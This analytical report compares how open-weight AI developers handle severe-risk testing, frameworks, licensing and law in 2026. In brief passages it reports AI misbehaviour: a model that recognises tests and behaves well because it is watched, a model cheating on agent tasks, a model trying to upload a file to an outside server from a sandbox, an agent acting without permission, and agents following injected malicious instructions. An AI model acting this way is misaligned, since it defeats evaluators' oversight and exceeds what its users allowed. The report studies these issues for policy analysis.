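On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six are Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could be the first outsider to check whether Meta follows its own framework, if the audit covers that.

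The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Meta did not (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common risk limits, so the Call asks for less than the Seoul commitments did two years earlier. An open-weight developer would struggle to send alerts about incidents that happen on other people's machines.

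### The six developers compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "None found" means that no public document was found, though the company may still have done the work. The table omits the Paris Call because only Meta's position on it is clear.

| Company and latest major open model | Pledges signed | Own safety framework | Severe-risk tests reported for that model | Loss of control covered | Outside testing |
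|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Muse Spark Open | Seoul; White House Accord | Yes | Yes; full report promised | Yes, in the framework | None found for this model; Apollo Research tested a closed one |
| Mistral: Large 4 | Seoul; EU code of practice | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek: V4.1-Flash | Chinese commitments, 2024 | None found | None found | None found | None found for this model; governments tested earlier ones |
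| Alibaba: Qwen3.8-Max | Chinese commitments, 2024 | None found | None found | Partly: has disclosed misaligned behaviour | None found for this model; a Chinese state institute tested earlier ones |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3.1 Pro | None found | None found | Hacking only | None found | None found for this model; US and UK governments tested Kimi K3 |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.3 | Seoul; Chinese commitments, 2024 | None of its own; co-wrote general guidance | Hacking only | Only through red lines in that guidance | Yes, by security partners before the weights came out |

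### Meta's results for open and closed models

Meta has published more about severe risk than the other five, but its fullest reports are about closed models. Its April *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has chapters on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It also explains how the company decided to launch the model and how it protects the weights from theft. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covered the same dangers for a version that outside developers could connect to their own tools.

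Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open describes "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but gives no figures from the retraining tests that the company's framework requires for open models. The documentation for Meta's smaller open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists the same three areas of severe risk and rates the chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower".

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a nearly finished version of the closed Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. If Muse Spark Open does the same, good results on loss-of-control tests are weaker evidence than they look. Meta deserves some credit for letting an outside group find this, since a company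 can avoid having to report such results by not commissioning the tests.

### What Mistral and Alibaba published

Mistral launched Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026). Mistral seems to have published no test results for the model on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If that is right, little has changed since 2023, when Röttger complained that Mistral had announced its first model without mentioning safety.

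The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. They also thought it had properly addressed an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Both findings are relevant to loss of control, but Alibaba has published no rules on what it would do if a model behaved dangerously. The reviewers' evidence predates the release of Qwen3.8-Max in August.

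### DeepSeek's safety evaluation in Nature

The most detailed safety evaluation DeepSeek has published came out in September 2025, eight months after the company released R1's weights. It accompanied a paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo and colleagues.

The researchers tested R1 for harmful answers using public and in-house question sets, many languages, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its training. They judged the model's built-in safety moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding DeepSeek's external filter improved safety, but downloaded copies can run without it.

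Guo's team at DeepSeek also wrote that when a jailbreak works, a model that reasons well can give a more workable plan for something dangerous, and that people can retrain a public model to weaken its protections. DeepSeek's founder did not raise this danger in four hours with investors. The team's tests mostly measured whether the model refused requests, rather than uplift, meaning how much it would add to someone's ability to cause harm.

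*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists peer review among the best practices for documenting an open model. Peer review is a strength of the R1 evaluation, but DeepSeek doesn't seem to have produced anything similar for V4.1-Flash.

### Tests by the Chinese and American governments

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which had announced the 2024 commitments, published test results for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the number in each class.

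| CAICT's risk class | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT mostly left out the models' names, so readers can't tell which two were high-risk. But only four models scored better than medium risk, and Alibaba had nine in the test, so at least five of Alibaba's were medium or high risk. The tests covered the safety of code-writing models, which is relevant to cyberattacks but not to biological weapons.

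CAICT's other results also mix different ideas of danger. Working with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful output when testers tried to manipulate it, but did not name the model. That finding may help regulators and the developer if CAICT told them privately which model it was, but it doesn't help a hospital choosing a model to download.

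American officials name the models they test but have been slow to publish the results. In *Red Lines*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counted only three Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models published by June 2026, all weeks or months after the models came out. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Such instructions typically come from an outsider trying to divert an agent from its user's task. The finding shows a serious weakness in the product, but it doesn't measure whether a user who wanted to cause a catastrophe could use the model to do so.

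The department was faster with Kimi K3 in July, reporting preliminary results while Moonshot could still have held back the weights.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot took its own precaution by removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

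The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the removal doubled them from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails can usually try again.

Moonshot gave up a high score that it could have advertised and extra skill that its customers who defend networks would have liked. That is decent evidence that the company takes misuse seriously enough to give something up to reduce it. The release is also evidence of how much it would give up, since the model whose weights it published still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor after the removal.

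The result also suggests why filtering out hacking is difficult. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, but hacking is closely related to ordinary programming, which Moonshot wants its model to do well. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. An agent connected to the internet can look up an attack technique it never learned. The model also scored 81% without being retrained on attack material.

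### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August it announced that the model was so good at this that the company would delay releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access to the model.

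Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, which later worked with Z.ai on safety guidance, said this was the first time to his knowledge that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which quotes Wagner, also reports that Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Such a model can clearly help defenders a great deal, but two weeks is not long for volunteers to repair that many flaws, unless Z.ai had told them about the flaws earlier.

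*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay, which only postponed access, with the policy at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests, then released the weights after its partners had finished their evaluation, but it doesn't seem to have published the partners' findings. Epoch AI's later Firefox test showed that the model could still exploit flaws, despite whatever Z.ai strengthened during the two-week delay.

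Moonshot and Z.ai are both Chinese companies that publish their weights and sell coding models. Neither nationality nor a belief in openness explains why one removed hacking material from training while the other added hacking practice.

### The guidance Z.ai helped to write

In November Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, the most specific guidance on open weights that any of the Chinese developers has endorsed. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining it, and argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

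They then sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer releases the model in stages or restricts who gets it.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends the release.

This is close to what the Seoul commitments called for, but Tse and colleagues address it to all developers, and it does not commit Z.ai to act. They also recommend lighter measures for models well behind the leading closed models, so their baseline moves as Meta's does, though they ask developers to review how risk accumulates across releases.

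Their list of risks omits loss of control. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and promise to add it if that changes. The red lines they borrow from an earlier framework do include it, so a model could still land in the red zone for that reason. The omission is defensible on the current evidence, but the main worry is that nobody could shut down every copy of an open model, and evidence of that would come only after it had happened.

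### How independent ratings treat openness and silence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the broadest comparison of company practice. Its July 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, then averages them within each area and averages the areas.

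| Area | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall** | **D+ (1.32)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **F (0.33)** |

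Moonshot is not in the index. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). The evidence predates Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.3's delayed release and Z.ai's guidance, so the grades for Meta and Z.ai in particular are out of date.

Releasing weights openly lowers a company's score in the index only slightly. One indicator measures whether a company stops people from using fine-tuning to disable safeguards, which no developer can guarantee once the weights are public. Another covers watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, which anyone running a downloaded model can remove. Both indicators fall under "current harms", where Z.ai and Alibaba nevertheless did better than Meta, which had just launched a closed flagship model. Reviewers marked Meta down there partly over children's safety.

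What companies leave undisclosed matters more, because the institute relies on their disclosures and admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also sent each company a survey and counts replying as one of its indicators. Meta and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Alibaba still scored only 0.01 points below Z.ai, so the survey can't explain much of the ranking.

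The index also grades opinions, which is a bigger difficulty. Companies gain credit for having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and for endorsing an October 2025 call, which the institute organised, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The reviewers criticised Mistral because its leaders downplay or dismiss frontier risk. Mistral's low grade is poor evidence that Mensch's views cause weak safety practice, because the grade partly measures those views. The missing framework and test results are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of Mensch.

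Other ratings test the models directly. In December the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst. But the model that cheated most often on its tasks was a closed one, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, December 2026).

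Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is narrower in scope and measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its tests include common tricks for getting round refusals, and it distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it. The distinction matters for open weights because people who download a model get only the model's own refusals.

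### Missing documents and missing work

A company can do safety work without publishing it. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but Meta refused. Under the code, a developer gives its safety framework to the EU's AI Office but does not always have to publish it, so Mistral may have a framework that only regulators have read. According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous abilities before each release without disclosing it, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

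What developers publish doesn't always match what they do. Moonshot has no published framework that anyone can find, yet it took a concrete and costly step against misuse. Meta's framework gives uplift studies a role, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies in its index had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model the institute assessed.

Undocumented testing is also less useful when the model is open, because outsiders run it and need to know what the developer tested and found. They can run some of the tests themselves, as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3, but usually only after the weights are out, when the results can no longer affect the decision to release them.

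## Whether belief, business or law best explains the differences

Business best explains which weights the six developers publish, and law explains part of what they write about risk. Belief in openness explains much less about their safety priorities.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Open developers resemble one another across borders more than they resemble closed developers at home | An open developer that handles risk like its closed neighbours |
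| Business | Release policy changes when a company's competitive position changes | A company that gives up a lot of revenue on principle |
| Law | Companies produce safety documents where a law requires them | Documents that appear without a legal duty, or are missing despite one |

The business explanation is the easiest to misuse, because almost any decision can look commercial afterwards. A company that trails its rivals, for example, might open a model to win users or close it to earn money. A fairer, more specific version is that a company sells access to a model when customers will pay well for it, and publishes the weights when it gains more from having many users.

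### What open developers have in common

Meta's safety documents resemble those of OpenAI, a closed developer in the same country, more than those of Mistral or DeepSeek. Meta and OpenAI have both published frameworks that sort models by level of danger, and both retrain an open model as an attacker might before releasing it. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework. Meta's similarity to OpenAI counts against belief as the explanation for the differences.

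The Future of Life Institute's grades, by contrast, place Meta nearer to the Chinese open developers than to Anthropic. In July Meta scored 0.44 points above Z.ai and 1.34 below Anthropic. But the grades also reward disclosure and leaders' opinions, so the documents are better evidence of what a company thinks it should test for.

Several open developers in different countries protect their revenue in a similar way. Meta and Moonshot both require a separate licence from businesses that earn above a set amount. Alibaba added a similar term when it published Qwen3.8-Max in August. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that the limit is $50 million in revenue for businesses that sell access to models or coding assistants, and that earlier Qwen models had a standard open-source licence with no such limit. Lambert explains that developers use these terms to get a share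 of the money when other firms resell their models.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that belief explains the differences. It lets anyone resell its models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says it does not keep a better one private. But it has published little about severe risk. If Liang's belief in openness is sincere, it has made DeepSeek more open but has not visibly led to more safety work.

### Alibaba's and Mistral's closed models

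Alibaba has alternated between open and closed models. It kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025, then launched three closed models in a single week of 2026, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. Alibaba's cloud division said it kept one of them, Qwen3.5-Omni, closed because the Omni models were less popular with developers on Hugging Face. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a continuing shift in which Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed while smaller models stayed open. Alibaba then opened Qwen3.8-Max, but closed Qwen4-Max in November.

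Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max but released those of its successor. If fear of misuse had driven these decisions, it should have released the weaker Max models and withheld the stronger ones.

Qwen4-Max might still have been the first model that Alibaba considered too dangerous to publish. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But these steps would have made the model safer to publish, and Alibaba took them for a model it could also protect with filters on its own servers. Withholding the weights may also have kept little from attackers. Kimi K3.1, whose weights were already public, scored 67.2 on one coding test, compared with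 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, although coding is only a rough guide to hacking.

The safety work may have had a commercial motive. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The Next Web connects the changes in Qwen4-Max to such scrutiny. A company that wants foreign customers has good reason to respond, so business pressure can also produce safety work, at least on faults that customers hear about.

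Mistral moved in the opposite direction. It had kept some of its best models closed to earn revenue, including Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, but in June 2026 it promised to open all its new ones. Mensch's beliefs can't explain the change, because he already saw no risk in open release in 2024. Mistral's market had changed more, because the American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 made independence much easier to sell.

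Mistral also sells products other than its models. In July Mensch urged businesses to adopt open models and train them on their own data. Stan points out that this advice leads businesses to Mistral's Studio and Forge products. A company that earns money from such tools loses less by giving the weights away.

Meta's return to open weights also fits the business explanation. By Lambert's account, Muse Spark Open was roughly level with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, while the closed Muse Wonder was similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta gave away a model that trailed free alternatives and kept the one that could compete with the best paid models. Keeping the stronger model closed is consistent with caution too, since a company's strongest model is usually its most dangerous. Meta's extra safety training on the open model is better evidence of caution, but Meta probably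 gave up little to do it. Lambert estimates that it lowered the model's score on a general index by about one point.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and earns most of its money from closed models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Competition probably played a part. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

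OpenAI had changed its policy before. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that the company released its first language model openly, released GPT-2 in stages because of possible harm, and kept GPT-3 closed. Observers noted that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open releases for reporting mainly how often the model refused harmful requests. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch.

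In the test, the researchers first rewarded a copy of the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, on competition puzzles.

The retrained model generally did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

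This was a more demanding test than any that Mistral or DeepSeek has reported for its own models, but OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release. It also argued that other open models were already about as capable on most of the biology tests, so its reasoning depends on a baseline that rises with every release. However, Wallace's team did not retrain the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

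On this evidence, a closed developer took more care over an open release than most developers that regularly release open models had. Meta's 2026 framework now requires similar retraining, and Z.ai's guidance with Concordia AI recommends it. Both open and closed developers, across the US and China, use or recommend the method, so it doesn't depend on what a company believes about openness.

### What the law requires

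The three sets of rules that matter most to these companies are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China |
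| Main concern with the most capable models | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Content, intellectual property and users' rights |
| Treatment of open weights | Exempt from some duties, unless the model carries systemic risk | No exemption | Same rules as closed models |
| Safety framework | For the regulator | Must be public | Not required |

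The EU exemption covers only some obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer of a free and open model does not have to provide technical documentation to regulators, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

A model loses the exemption if its licence isn't truly free. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require an extra licence above a certain number of users. Revenue limits, such as Meta's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's, look similar, so models released under them probably don't qualify.

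The exemption also ends at the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. If it loses, it must evaluate the model, including by trying to attack it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. (Protection from theft is an odd duty for a company that is about to give the model away.)

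Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by a rough estimate it would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ after about 400 trillion. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion, so it would reach them after about 18 trillion and 175 trillion. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used at least as many for Qwen3.8-Max, that model is over the European threshold but probably not the Californian one. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of computation.

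The Act has a gap that particularly affects open weights. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing safeguards takes far less computation, so the people who do it fall outside these rules, and the original developer has to foresee what they will do.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act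 Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for such risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as releasing it.

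*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the Chinese measures put less emphasis on the particular dangers of advanced AI, such as unplanned abilities or behaviour. The measures apply to a chatbot that serves people in China, but they don't cover someone in Brazil who downloads the same model.

### Whether the documents follow the law

A company can show that it complies with the EU Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral among the signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta or any of the four Chinese developers. Meta objected that the code restricts innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025).

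Belief doesn't explain why Mistral signed and Meta refused, since Mistral's chief executive dismisses extreme risks and Meta has rules for them. Mistral had more to gain commercially from signing, because it makes most of its sales in Europe and wants European governments as customers. Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as Elon Musk's company xAI did while rejecting the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta must still comply with the law, but because it refused to sign, it has to show its compliance in some other way.

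EU law doesn't require developers to publish their frameworks, so Mistral's lack of a public one isn't evidence against the legal explanation. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Mistral had published only a method for moderating what users type, and no tests of dangerous capabilities. Mistral might have published more if the law had required it.

California's law, SB 53, best explains the differences, and Meta's behaviour fits it well. Meta published its second framework three months after the law took effect. In it, Meta covers loss of control, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and promises a public risk report for each frontier release, all of which correspond to parts of the law. But Meta's first framework appeared in February 2025, before California had passed SB 53. The Seoul pledge better explains that one, so the law may have shaped what Meta wrote without being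 the reason it began publishing frameworks.

If law explained the Chinese companies' behavior, they would test thoroughly for political content and publish little about weapons or loss of control, which is roughly what they have done. But none of these rules required Moonshot and Alibaba to remove attack material from training, or Z.ai to delay releasing its weights. Officials may have asked for some of this privately, perhaps in their reported talks with Alibaba and Zhipu in July. If they did, the state influenced the companies without passing a law, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that influence from a business decision.

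### Two attempts to separate country from openness

In November 2026, for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The models came from 33 developers, 17 of them American and 13 Chinese, and 119 of the models had open weights. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered. Kauk then compared the answers statistically, adjusting for each model's price, release date and other features.

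The models' median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, with an odds ratio of 1.25, so if an American model answered 10%, a similar Chinese one would answer about 12%. The plausible range for that ratio was 1.03 to 1.52, but a joint test of all the regions fell just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.069). Open weights made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 0.98, which would turn 10% into 9.8%. Price made a larger difference, with the estimate for an otherwise typical model rising from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest.

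The finding that open models don't treat extinction as less likely is only weak evidence against belief as an explanation, because a model's answer is a poor guide to what its developer thinks. Kauk warns that "model outputs are not beliefs". The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters. If developers' opinions came through clearly, Mistral's models should give very low figures, but Kauk reports results by region, not by company. He also used a single prompt in English, so the small Chinese effect might disappear with a prompt in Chinese.

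Björkegren used financial data to try to separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of openness. Across 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, he found that US government bond yields tended to rise around open releases and fall around closed ones. Among open releases, the changes in yields did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other developers. Investors may therefore care more about how a model is released than about which country it comes from, but the sample is small and bond yields don't measure anyone's safety priorities.

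### Researchers' opinions by country

If national culture shaped companies' priorities, AI researchers in different countries might also disagree about the risk of extinction. No survey seems to have published their estimates by country. The question Kauk used comes from a 2023 survey, where 1,321 AI researchers answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but nine-tenths of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Researchers disagree so much that even a real difference between countries might be small compared with the differences within each one.

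An earlier survey in the same series, from 2016, did compare researchers' forecasts by region. Those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in about 74. The answers are ten years old and don't show which group was more worried.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Six companies are too few for a proper statistical test. Mistral is the only French one, so anything unusual about it could come from French politics, European customers or Mensch himself. Testing the belief explanation also requires comparing open developers with closed ones in the same country, which these cases allow only in the United States. China offers the cleanest comparison, because four open developers share a government and a shortage of chips. They still differ in their licences, how they handle hacking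 data and whether they keep their best models closed.

The causes also overlap. American chip controls are law, but they affect Chinese companies by changing which choices are profitable. Mensch's case for independence is both a political belief and a sales pitch, and the American restrictions of June 2026 strengthened both. A company may also choose its market because of its beliefs, so a later decision made for business reasons can still stem from those beliefs.

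Public statements made for effect don't settle which explanation is best, and few decisions have cost a company enough to reveal its motives. If Mistral catches up with the American laboratories, it could earn much more by selling exclusive access to its best model. Publishing the weights anyway would be better evidence that it believes in openness than anything the company has said so far.
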